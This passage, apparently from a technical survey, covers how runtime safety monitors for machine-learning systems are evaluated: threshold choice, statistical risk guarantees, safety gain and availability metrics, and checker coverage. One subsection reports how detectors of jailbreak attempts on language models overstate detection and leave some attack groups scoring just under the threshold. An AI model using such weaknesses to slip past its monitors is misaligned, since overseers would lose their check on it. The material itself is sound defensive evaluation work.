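The range rules out both having no monitor and rejecting everything, but it doesn't determine whether B or C is better. Averaging could settle that choice. Flores and colleagues average over a bounded range of class frequencies, with equal weight on every value, because experts find it easier to state two limits than the parameters of a Beta distribution. This is better than using the default H-measure, which for most safety applications averages over ratios that nobody considers plausible.

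Even within an agreed range, the average can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If every ratio from 10 to 100 is equally likely, the mean ratio is 55, and C has a slightly lower average loss than B (416 against 428). If the ratio is instead uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale, so that 10 to 20 is as likely as 50 to 100, the mean is 39, and B has the lower average loss (333 against 384). The team's agreement on the range gives no reason to prefer either distribution.

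Drummond and Holte quote Adams and Hand's earlier warning that an average over all cost ratios is worthless if two ROC curves cross and the true ratio is known to lie on one side of the crossing. A good alternative is to report results across a range of values, as Lei and colleagues did in UtilityBench when they recalculated their rankings for refusal penalties from 0 to 64. The order of the 20 models barely changed between 0.5 and 4, began to shift noticeably at 8 and changed substantially from 16 onwards, with cautious models falling and GPT-5.6 Sol rising. For the safety team, the most useful figure is the break-even ratio of 52, because its members only have to agree on whether a missed error is worse than 52 false alarms, not on an exact ratio.

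## Choosing the threshold before deployment

AUROC and cost curves describe a monitor's performance across thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one. An engineer must choose it in advance, usually without having seen the failures the monitor will face. Dang and colleagues used six methods to set one monitor's threshold and tested each result on the same images. AUROC was 0.848 every time, but the detection rate ranged from 0.61 to 0.97 and the false-alarm rate from 0.16 to 0.45.

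### A quantile of scores on normal data

The simplest method needs no failures. The engineer runs the monitor on n normal inputs, chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate α, and sets

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the n scores.

With 200 inputs and α = 0.05, the threshold is about the tenth-highest score. One of the two versions of FPR@95 uses this threshold.

The method controls the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate. It is also imprecise when n is small, because the true false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/n). For a budget of α = 5%, this is 1.5 percentage points with 200 inputs and 0.7 with 1,000. If the budget is 1% and the engineer has only 200 inputs, the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores, so one unusual input can change it substantially.

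### A search over known failures

An engineer who has some labelled failures can take both kinds of error into account. The engineer scores every input in a validation set, sorts the scores, tries a threshold at each position, and keeps the one with the best value of some measure. If the costs of the errors are known, that measure is the expected cost. Otherwise, many engineers use F1.

F1 can favour a useless threshold when failures are common. A monitor that rejects everything has a detection rate of 1 and a precision equal to the failure rate π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). If 80% of the validation inputs are failures, its F1 is 0.89. A monitor that catches 80% of those failures and raises false alarms on 10% of the other inputs scores 0.88. In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, tuning for F1 produced a threshold that rejected every test input in 116 of 864 runs.

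They tried two remedies. One was to repeat examples from the rarer class until failures and non-failures were roughly balanced, and then use F1. The other was to replace F1 with the g-mean,

g-mean = √(D × (1 − F)),

where D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Rejecting everything gives a g-mean of zero, and the failure rate has no effect on it. Balanced F1 led to more detections, and the g-mean led to fewer false alarms.

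### The leak in a best-F1 threshold

Some evaluators choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 score on the test set and report that score. As with DS-F1, this rewards luck. Suppose two of ten predictions are failures and the monitor's scores are random. For any number of alarms fixed in advance, the expected F1 is at most 0.33. If the evaluator instead tries every threshold and keeps the best F1, the result averages 0.50 over all possible orderings of the predictions.

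Tuning the threshold on test data fits it to the kind of failure in that data, even when the test set is large and luck matters less. Tuning on one half of the data and testing on the other removes the effect of luck, but both halves contain the same kind of failure. The threshold therefore still suits a threat that the engineer may not be able to foresee before deployment. Dang and colleagues note that many studies tune their monitors on such a split.

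### Thresholds for unforeseen threats

To measure how much this knowledge matters, Dang and colleagues tested four monitors on six image classifiers. They used the same three datasets as Guérin and colleagues, with the same mix of novel classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks, nine threats for each dataset. Each threat served in turn as the target, which gave 216 cases. The test set always contained familiar images and images with the target threat. The tuning set contained other familiar images, either alone or with images of the target threat, the eight other threats, or all nine. They counted wrong predictions as failures, so even the familiar images supplied some failures for tuning.

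Tuning on familiar images and the target threat worked best. The researchers concluded that a monitor cannot be expected to do as well against a threat missing from the tuning data. Without the target threat, the best approach was to tune for the g-mean on familiar images alone. Compared with adding the eight other threats and tuning for balanced F1, this gave a better g-mean on the test set (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰) and no significant difference in F1. When the tuning set already contained those eight threats, adding the target made no significant difference, probably because the others outnumbered it.

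The next table shows the six thresholds from the start of this section. The monitor was Mahalanobis, the classifier was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and the target threat was an adversarial attack.

| Tuning data | Measure | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | g-mean | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Familiar images and target threat | g-mean | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Familiar images and other threats | g-mean | 0.61 | 0.16 |
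| Familiar images | balanced F1 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Familiar images and target threat | balanced F1 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Familiar images and other threats | balanced F1 | 0.94 | 0.35 |

With the g-mean, the other threats pushed the threshold too high. They included many altered images that had suspicious scores even though the classifier still read them correctly, and the search raised the threshold to avoid rejecting these images. The researchers chose this example because its results varied widely, so the gaps are larger than usual.

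The study's advice is to tune the threshold on familiar images alone, using the g-mean, when nobody knows which threats to expect. If a safety analysis has identified a particular threat, the engineer should add examples of that threat only. This is sensible for the two balanced measures in the study, but tuning with the g-mean does not keep false alarms below a set limit. In the example, the recommended threshold rejects almost a third of the correct predictions, which few drivers would accept. The 95% quantile did worse than the g-mean on both balanced measures and caught fewer errors, but it raised fewer false alarms, so an engineer with a strict limit on them still has reason to use it.

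### False-alarm budgets on real users' prompts

A threshold set at a quantile stays within its false-alarm budget only if normal inputs in deployment resemble those used for calibration. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AUROC* on detectors that look for attempts to get around a language model's safety training. They set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 harmless prompts from a curated instruction dataset, then measured false alarms on harmless prompts from real users. The table shows the results for MTK, a detector that compares the model's internal response to a prompt with its responses to known harmless and harmful prompts.

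| Language model | False alarms, threshold from curated prompts | False alarms, threshold from real prompts | Mean detection rate, threshold from real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 0.74 |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 0.55 |

Curated prompts received lower scores than real ones, so the threshold set on them was too low. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly raise the measured rate to about 9%, but all four rates in the second column are higher. Sample size does not explain the gap either, because thresholds from equally small sets of real prompts gave fewer false alarms. The problem also occurred outside MTK, on a second collection of real prompts, where thresholds set on curated prompts exceeded the false-alarm budget in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

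Recalibrating on about 1,000 real prompts brought the false alarm rate close to 5%, but it also showed that much of MTK's apparent detection rate had come from the extra alarms. The mean detection rate over twelve groups of attack prompts fell from 0.97 to 0.57 on Llama-2 and from 0.93 to 0.74 on Llama-3.

Detection remained uneven across the groups after recalibration. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one group but detected only 0.2% of its prompts. For the same group on Llama-2, the detection rate rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The group's prompts had very similar scores just below the threshold, so a small change in the threshold could make the detector catch nearly all of them or hardly any. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the false-alarm rate achieved on realistic traffic and a separate detection rate for each group.

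### Bounding the error rate of accepted predictions

Some applications call for a limit on selective risk. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, warn that a threshold chosen to match the limit exactly on held-out data can exceed it on new data. A statistical bound adds a margin for chance. Suppose that, at a threshold fixed in advance, the monitor accepts m labelled predictions, of which k are wrong. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound U is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

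P(Binomial(m, U) ≤ k) = δ.

With confidence 1 − δ, the true selective risk is at most U. If there are no errors, the formula simplifies to

U = 1 − δ^(1/m).

To show with 95% confidence that selective risk is below 1%, an engineer needs m accepted predictions with no errors, where 0.99^m ≤ 0.05. This gives m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the engineer needs 299 accepted predictions. If one of them is wrong, the requirement rises to 473. With a coverage of 0.8, getting 299 accepted predictions takes about 374 labelled inputs.

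A monitor can meet the limit and still fail this test. If its true selective risk is 0.5%, the chance of 299 accepted predictions without an error is only 22%. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the chance of passing such a test its availability, and calculates how much data is needed to reach a given availability. For a limit of 10% and a true selective risk of 5%, an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence requires 179 accepted predictions. For the guarantee to hold for each of 50 groups of inputs at once, every group needs 450. If the true risk in each group is 9% instead of 5%, every group needs 13,407. The number of predictions needed per group therefore depends far more on the margin between the true risk and the limit than on the number of groups.

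The bound also assumes that the engineer tests only one threshold. If the engineer tests several, one might pass by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) proposes a search that tests only a few thresholds. The algorithm sorts the m calibration predictions by confidence, starts in the middle, and computes the bound there. If the bound is below the limit, the next threshold accepts more predictions; otherwise it accepts fewer. The search takes about log₂ m steps, and each step computes its bound using δ divided by the number of steps. With 1,000 calibration predictions there are ten steps, so the smallest error-free sample that can meet a 1% limit rises from 299 to 528.

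On ImageNet, the algorithm accepted almost 60% of images and guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, that the correct class was missing from the model's five best guesses in at most 2% of them. Jürgens and colleagues applied the same algorithm to a model that identifies molecules from mass spectra. The observed risk stayed below the limit at every setting they tested, but the calibration and evaluation data were two halves of one test set and so were likely to resemble each other. A guarantee also cannot make up for a weak base model. The model's first choice was right for only 13% of spectra, so the algorithm could accept few of its answers while keeping the risk low.

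*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) examined how the choice of monitor score affects such guarantees. It used a ResNet-18 with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the base model and limited selective risk to 5%. The next table gives the share of test images accepted under a guarantee for three scores: the entropy of the class probabilities, the distance of an image's features from the average for its predicted class, and a combination of these two with softmax confidence.

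| Calibration images | Entropy | Distance | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 500 | 80.6% | no guarantee | 67.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 62.0% | 80.6% |

A worse ranking is especially harmful when labels are scarce, because a few more errors among the accepted images can push the bound over the limit. The procedure was also strict, because Gogulapati wanted one guarantee to cover 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size. Each combination therefore had to pass at a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/315, which requires at least 171 accepted images even if every prediction is correct. A single threshold fixed in advance would require 59. With 1,000 calibration images, only 2.05% of the predictions accepted using entropy were wrong, well below the 5% limit.

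*ShiftGuard* reports results only for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, not for shifted data. Gogulapati states that the guarantees do not extend to other data.

### Guarantees that hold on average

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a method that needs less data but makes a weaker promise. It works with any loss between 0 and a maximum B that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. For a monitor, the loss could be 1 for an accepted error and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the generalized risk. The engineer computes the average loss on n calibration inputs at each threshold, written R(τ), and chooses the least cautious threshold for which

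n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term assigns the next input the worst possible loss. With 999 calibration inputs and a limit of 2%, the monitor may accept at most 19 errors. Selective risk does not fit this method directly, because it can increase when the monitor rejects a correct prediction. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) studies losses that can both rise and fall as the threshold changes.

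The expected loss on the next input is then at most α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this expectation also averages over the calibration data, so the threshold from a particular calibration set can have a higher expected loss. One suitable loss, according to *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), is the false negative rate, the share of failures missed. An engineer can keep this rate at or below 5% on average with only 19 examples of failures, by setting the threshold at the lowest of their scores. But the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is then 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 failures.

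Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration inputs and the next input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes independent draws from one distribution. A guarantee on missed failures therefore holds only if future failures resemble those in the calibration set, which an engineer cannot promise for an unforeseen threat.

### When the data change

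Priye and colleagues measured how distribution shift affects a guarantee on selective risk. Their base model sorts users' requests by purpose, and a threshold limits selective risk to 10%. In the original data, 6.25% of requests fitted none of the known purposes. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, selective risk at the same threshold rose to 24.7%.

If the engineer knows the new share exactly, reweighting the calibration data can restore the guarantee. Reweighting with the exact share reduced selective risk to 6.5%, but coverage was only 0.46. With an estimated share, coverage was 0.69, but selective risk was 13.3%, over the limit. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* describes a similar difficulty. Large weights require more calibration data, and capping them generally introduces bias.

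Reweighting does not help if the inputs look the same but the model is wrong more often. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some confident correct predictions into errors. At a severity of 5%, new labels brought selective risk down to 8.7% at a coverage of 0.52. At 10%, no threshold passed the test in any run, so the system rejected everything. A statistical check on 2,000 requests detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time, so waiting for an alarm about the shift itself was not a safe alternative.

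Separate thresholds for different groups can protect against a change in the mix of inputs. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this by giving three language models a larger share of hard science questions than the calibration data contained. With a single threshold, risk exceeded the 10% limit in 15% to 47% of trials, depending on the model, while group thresholds controlled the risk in each group for two of the three models. Conformal risk control limits only the average risk, which was still within the limit, at 9.9%, for the model with the 47% figure. Group thresholds require the system to identify each input's group during deployment, and each group needs its own calibration data.

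A more direct solution is to keep collecting labels during deployment. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) applies this to power grids, where operators check whether losing one component would overload others. A fast model decides which cases can skip a full calculation. In every time window, the system runs the full calculation on a random sample of cases and uses the results to reset the threshold. The guarantee then holds for that window however the data have changed. Even if the fast model is useless, the guarantee still holds, but the system has to run more full calculations. The method needs correct answers quickly for the sampled cases. A grid operator can calculate them, but for a car's road-sign classifier, people may have to label the images after the drive.

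## Measuring the effect on the whole system: safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A threshold determines which predictions a monitor rejects, but whether a rejection helps depends on the fallback. An evaluator can observe the consequences directly in a simulator. Ferreira and colleagues describe studies that run the same scenario with and without the monitor, then check when the monitor prevented dangerous behaviour and when it interrupted the system unnecessarily. Guerin and colleagues based three metrics on this comparison. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost because of the monitor.

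### From rewards to the three metrics

The method starts with two scores for the state of the world, z, which covers the system and its surroundings. The safety reward r_S(z) is high in a safe situation and low in a dangerous one, and engineers derive it from a safety analysis. The mission reward r_M(z) measures progress on the task. For example, a car would get a very low safety reward for hitting a pedestrian and a low mission reward for standing still.

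A prediction at time t affects what happens afterwards, so the evaluator adds up all the rewards from the next moment until the run ends at time T:

safety return R_S = Σ r_S(z_k), summed from k = t + 1 to T;

mission return R_M = Σ r_M(z_k), summed from k = t + 1 to T.

The evaluator then compares three versions of the system in the same situation: the base model f alone, f with the monitor m, and a perfect model f* that is always right. The metrics are average differences between their returns:

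safety gain SG = average of R_S(f with m) − R_S(f);

residual hazard RH = average of R_S(f*) − R_S(f with m);

availability cost AC = average of R_M(f) − R_M(f with m).

The average runs over the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and common situations count for more than rare ones. If we add the first two metrics, the return of the monitored system cancels:

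SG + RH = average of R_S(f*) − R_S(f).

The right-hand side is the hazard of the model without a monitor, so the sum is the same for every monitor tested on the same model and data. Guerin and colleagues give this equation correctly, but their text names availability cost and residual hazard as the complementary pair.

Four invented situations show how the metrics can differ from a count of errors. The safety return is −1 if a collision follows and 0 otherwise, and the mission return is the fraction of the next minute that the car spends moving.

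| Situation | Monitor | Safety return, model alone | Safety return, with monitor | Mission return, model alone | Mission return, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign misread, another car crossing | alarm | −1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Limit of 30 misread as 20 | accepts | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sign read correctly, empty road | alarm | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Sign read correctly, truck close behind | alarm | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

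The monitor catches one of the two errors, and the error it misses is harmless. But its safety gain is zero, because it prevents one collision and causes another. The residual hazard is 0.25 and the availability cost is 0.50. The justified alarm at the stop sign accounts for part of that cost because it also took up driving time.

### Estimating the metrics on labelled data

For most real systems, nobody can calculate what would happen after every prediction or list every situation in the operational design domain. Guerin and colleagues therefore let the evaluator approximate the returns with whatever information is available and average them over a labelled test set, which has to represent the conditions of use.

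The simplest approximation for a classifier uses only zeros and ones. The safety return is 0 if the monitor accepts a wrong prediction and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the monitor rejects a correct prediction and 1 otherwise. Without a monitor, every wrong prediction has a safety return of 0. Adding the monitor raises this to 1 for each error it rejects, so the safety gain is the number of detected failures divided by the number of inputs. The other two metrics follow in the same way:

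SG = TP/n = πD; RH = FN/n = π(1 − D); AC = FP/n = (1 − π)F.

Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are therefore the detection rate, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, respectively, each multiplied by the share of inputs it applies to. Residual hazard is the same as generalized risk. The next table gives the values for the road-sign monitors, with wrong predictions counted as failures.

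| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Residual hazard | 0.082 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Availability cost | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.250 |

B is better than A on all three metrics. C removes more hazard than B but reduces availability more, so choosing between them requires a cost ratio, as in the expected-cost formula. The metrics add information beyond the operating point and the failure rate only if the returns describe what the system does, which returns of zero and one do not.

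Guerin and colleagues first tried zero-one returns on CIFAR-10, using a small network with 79% accuracy on the ordinary test images. They created a shift by changing the brightness of the test images. Both monitors flagged images with unusual features, using thresholds meant to reject 30% of the training images. One took the features from the classifier, and the other took them from an auto-encoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The table gives their results for detecting wrong predictions, along with the rates these results imply.

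| Source of features | SG | RH | AC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-encoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The monitor with classifier features rejected correct and wrong predictions at the same rate, so random alarms on 23% of the images would have had the same safety gain and availability cost. Even random alarms produce a safety gain, just as they improve generalized risk, so an evaluator should compare a monitor against random alarms raised equally often.

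Guerin and colleagues also scored the monitors on detecting altered brightness. The auto-encoder monitor again had a much higher safety gain, because its features revealed the change more clearly.

### Measuring braking and landing in two ways

Two further experiments compared the number of errors the base model made with the effect on a vehicle. In the first, a simulated car drives along a city street until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if its object detector finds a pedestrian in a critical region ahead. The monitor raises an alarm and stops the car if image contrast is too low or if detection boxes appear implausibly from one frame to the next. Guerin and colleagues ran this scene 53 times with twelve kinds of image fault, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, most of them at several strengths.

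The evaluation first counted each frame with a false or missed detection as a failure. It then counted collisions and measured availability by how long the car kept moving.

The second experiment used the drone landing system from the first section. A network labels each pixel of an aerial image, and the system proposes circular landing zones where the labels show no roads or buildings. The monitor examines each zone again at full resolution and rejects it if it finds a road or building. The test used 70 images and five altered versions of each, 420 in total.

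One evaluation asked whether the monitor rejected the unsafe zones among the candidates. The other scored the place where the drone would come down. A place with any road or building scores 0, and any other place scores

κ + (1 − κ) × (1 − average hazard of its pixels),

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the gap between forbidden and acceptable places. Guerin and colleagues did not measure availability here, because an emergency landing has no purpose except safety.

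The two evaluations use different scales, so their safety gains are not directly comparable. Dividing the safety gain by the unmonitored hazard, SG + RH, gives the share of the hazard that the monitor removed.

| Test | Harm measured by | SG | RH | Share removed | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 76% | 0.065 |
| Braking | collisions | 0.075 | 0.075 | 50% | 0.800 |
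| Landing | unsafe candidate zones | 0.805 | 0.195 | 81% | not measured |
| Landing | place of landing | 0.108 | 0.212 | 34% | not measured |

The two landing figures for candidate zones add up to 1. If they were shares of all candidates, every candidate would have been unsafe. They are more likely shares of the unsafe zones alone, in which case 0.805 is the detection rate.

In both experiments, the monitor looks considerably worse when the evaluation includes what the vehicle does. But the estimate for braking is imprecise because it rests on about eight collisions (15% of 53 drives), of which the monitor prevented four. Even if the drives were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share prevented would run from 16% to 84%. All the drives also used the same scene, so the result may not hold for other streets.

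Availability cost changes because a false alarm loses only one frame in the frame-by-frame count, whereas any alarm in the simulation stops the car for good. One false alarm at step 44 of a 220-step simulated drive therefore loses 80% of the drive. A real car could often start again, which would reduce the loss.

### How rejecting a landing zone can reduce safety

Rejecting a landing zone can reduce safety, because the drone still has to come down somewhere. Suppose it is above a road and has found one meadow, with a score of 0.9. The monitor mistakes a dark patch of grass for tarmac and rejects the meadow. With no other candidate, the drone comes down by parachute on the road, which scores 0, so the safety gain for that image is −0.9.

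The candidate-zone evaluation does not count this harm because only accepted unsafe zones reduce its safety return. A monitor that rejected every zone would have a perfect score, although the drone would then always land by parachute at its current position. Even correctly rejecting an unsafe zone changes nothing if the drone would not have selected it, and rejecting the selected zone helps only if the drone lands somewhere safer.

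Guerin and colleagues found that the safety gain was sometimes negative when the monitor rejected good options. Earlier sections treated missed failures as dangerous and false alarms as an inconvenience, which is right only if the fallback is safe. If the fallback is dangerous, false alarms add to the residual hazard, and an engineer may need to raise the alarm threshold to make the system safer.

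### Three kinds of monitor on a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues used the three metrics with zero-one returns to test a combination of monitors on their runway detector. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the operational design domain by comparing its position and attitude with fixed limits. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a roll of no more than 10 degrees. Satellite positioning and motion sensors could provide the position and attitude measurements. The domain also requires clear daylight, but the monitor could not check for it because the dataset had no weather records.

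Images that pass this check go to an OOD monitor, which rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy (variety in the pixel values) or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training data. The network then tries to detect the runway, and the monitor described in the first section checks the network's internal features. Dario and colleagues call this an OMS monitor because it checks for signs that this particular network is failing.

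The failure rate without a monitor was 0.202. In the next table, the rates in the last two columns follow from the published metrics.

| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Design domain and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
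| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, at an availability cost of about 0.3. This is a weak result, because they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch 41% of the errors. Only the OMS monitor, when used alone, was clearly better than random alarms. Dario and colleagues concluded that the availability was still too low for a safety-critical system.

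They also concluded that the monitors are complementary, because the combined safety gain (0.097) is close to the sum of the separate gains (0.127). But three monitors that caught errors independently, at the rates in the table, would do about as well, together catching 51% of errors compared with the 48% observed. The result shows that the monitors mostly catch different errors, but not that each is good at catching a particular kind.

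The design-domain monitor also has the job of keeping the system within its approved conditions, which these returns do not measure. An alarm outside those conditions counts as lost availability only if people expected the system to work there. The original definition averages over the operational design domain, so the test would not include images from outside it.

Subtracting the first row of the table from the last leaves only the images inside the limits. The network got about 20% of these wrong. The OOD and OMS monitors together caught 33% of these errors and rejected 24% of the correct detections. The network's error rate outside the limits was only slightly higher, at 22%, which explains why the design-domain monitor was little better than chance at catching errors.

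A second experiment added blur, fog, noise and other corruptions to the same images, at three strengths each. In six of the 15 combinations, the OOD monitor reduced the residual hazard to zero by rejecting practically every image. Under medium defocus blur, for example, its safety gain was 0.421 and its availability cost 0.579, which add up to 1. Dario and colleagues consider these rejections acceptable because such corruption is rare. The rejections may well be sensible, but a residual hazard of zero here is not evidence that the monitor can separate good predictions from bad ones.

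The OMS monitor did badly under the strongest noise, raising alarms on 6% of the images that the network got wrong and 46% of those it got right. This is likely because the monitor checks the features of the boxes that the network draws, so it has nothing to check if noise hides the runway and the network draws no box.

### Using the sum to check published results

SG + RH must be the same for every monitor in a comparison, so readers can use the sum to check whether published figures can be compared. Salvi and colleagues compared their driving monitor with four others. Theirs uses fuzzy rules, which rate how closely driving conditions match typical cases instead of giving a strict yes or no. The table gives their results when any missed object counts as a failure, and adds SG + RH for each monitor.

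| Monitor | SG | RH | SG + RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.396 | 0.236 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.475 | 0.208 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.206 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.475 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.414 | 0.014 |

The sums differ, although all five monitors were meant to monitor the same object detector under the same conditions. Naive Bayes and the neural network have one sum, and the decision tree and the fuzzy rules have another. The same pairs match when only misses that could cause a crash count as failures. The researchers may have used two versions of the test set, so comparisons between monitors with different sums are unreliable.

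Of the two monitors with a matching sum, the decision tree removed 47% of the hazard and the fuzzy rules removed 4%. Salvi and colleagues consider the fuzzy monitor's results favourable because it interrupted the car much less. However, the break-even formula from the section on costs gives the decision tree the lower expected cost if a missed failure is at least about 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm.

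Salvi and colleagues say the safety gain was small because they tested only in conditions where the detector seemed reliable, which left little hazard to remove. This is plausible for dangerous misses, which were rare, but not for misses in general, because the detector missed something in about 41% of the images.

### How far the metrics unify evaluation

Guerin and colleagues present the metrics as a way to unify evaluation across tasks, and other researchers have applied them outside perception. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (2024), a benchmark of methods that check language models as they run, uses all three metrics and adds AUROC and running time. A slow monitor can delay a response, and the three metrics include that harm only if the returns account for it.

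Two results that use the same metrics are not necessarily comparable, because each evaluator defines the returns. The braking monitor's availability cost was 0.065 or 0.800 on the same drives, depending on how the evaluator defined the mission. Smaller choices, such as the value of κ, also matter. Suppose a monitor moves a drone from a place with an average hazard of 0.1 to one with 0.9, both free of roads and buildings. The safety score falls by 0.80 if κ is 0, but by 0.16 if κ is 0.8. Neither value is wrong, but the evaluator needs to justify the choice.

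Returns measured in a simulator also depend on how realistic the simulator is. The braking experiment assumed that the car stops from one frame to the next. With real brakes, the car might have hit some of the four pedestrians it avoided. When each prediction is scored by what happens after it, a collision late in a drive lowers the safety return of every earlier prediction, including correct ones that had nothing to do with the collision. Comparing whole drives with and without the monitor is easier to interpret.

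The three numbers alone also do not determine a ranking. The braking monitor prevented four collisions in 53 drives but reduced driving time by 80%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the evaluator weighs collisions against lost time.

Guerin and colleagues accept some of these limits. They say a result holds only for one base model in one operational design domain, and they doubt that an application-independent evaluation is realistic. Their framework gives results a common format, but the values are not on a common scale. Its main benefit is that it requires evaluators to state their assumptions about harm, which a detection rate alone does not show.

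### Checker coverage in dependability engineering

Dependability engineers had a related metric, coverage, long before these three. It applies to a system in which a primary component does the work and a checker looks for errors in its output. Coverage is the probability that the checker flags a given failure of the primary, which is the detection rate under the error label. The probability of an undetected failure is the primary's failure rate multiplied by one minus the coverage, which equals the residual hazard with zero-one returns.

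Guerin and colleagues wanted a more flexible metric, because coverage treats every output as either right or wrong and every failure as equally hazardous. Coverage also leaves out false alarms.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, showed that a checker's coverage also depends on the primary it is paired with. Replacing the primary changes which failures reach the checker, and this can change the coverage to any value between 0 and 1. The same warning applies to all of these metrics.

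They also showed that averaging coverage over different kinds of input can be misleading. If e is the primary's failure rate on a kind of input and C is the checker's coverage there,

undetected failure rate = (mean e) × (1 − mean C) − covariance of e and C.

Suppose a car takes half of its images by day and half at night. The base model fails on 2% of day images, and the monitor catches 90% of these failures. At night, the model fails on 38% of images, and the monitor catches 50% of these failures. The mean failure rate is 0.20 and the mean coverage is 0.70, so using the means alone gives an undetected failure rate of 0.20 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.06. The true rate is 0.096, because most failures happen at night, when the monitor is worse. The covariance between failure rate and coverage is −0.036, which accounts for the difference.

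A test with artificial faults can fail for the same reason. Popov and Strigini argue that exposing a computer to stronger radiation than usual can give a good estimate of coverage if the mix of faults stays the same and only their frequency rises. There is no such assurance with software faults, because the faults that testers insert may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Testing with them may even rank competing products in the wrong order. The braking experiment, which used smoke and missing pixels, may have a similar problem, since real cameras may fail in a different mix of ways.

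Popov and Strigini also pointed out that improving the primary can make the whole system worse, for example if a repair removes failures that the checker caught and introduces others it misses. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in simulated driving. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on 2,400 trips.

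Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The same drive was then replayed with the monitor allowed to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This kept the two drives identical up to that point, so the comparison showed whether the monitor could have prevented that particular crash. Coverage was the share of crashes prevented.

| Traffic | Training stage | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
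|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the network at stage 5 crashed 26% less often than at stage 2 when it drove alone, but 18% more often with the monitor. Most of the crashes that further training removed were ones the monitor could already prevent. An engineer who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed that it stayed the same would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre at stage 5, averaged over all four traffic conditions, but the actual figure was 0.174.

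The network still drove very badly at every stage, and Terrosi and colleagues present the numbers to show that the effect can occur, not to estimate how common it is. In their replay, the monitor also could not cause an accident. They note that in road tests of some autonomous vehicles, other cars often hit the vehicle from behind after it brakes hard, so a complete simulation would also have to count crashes that follow false alarms. They advise testing the base model and the monitor together again after every change to the base model, even one that makes it safer by itself.

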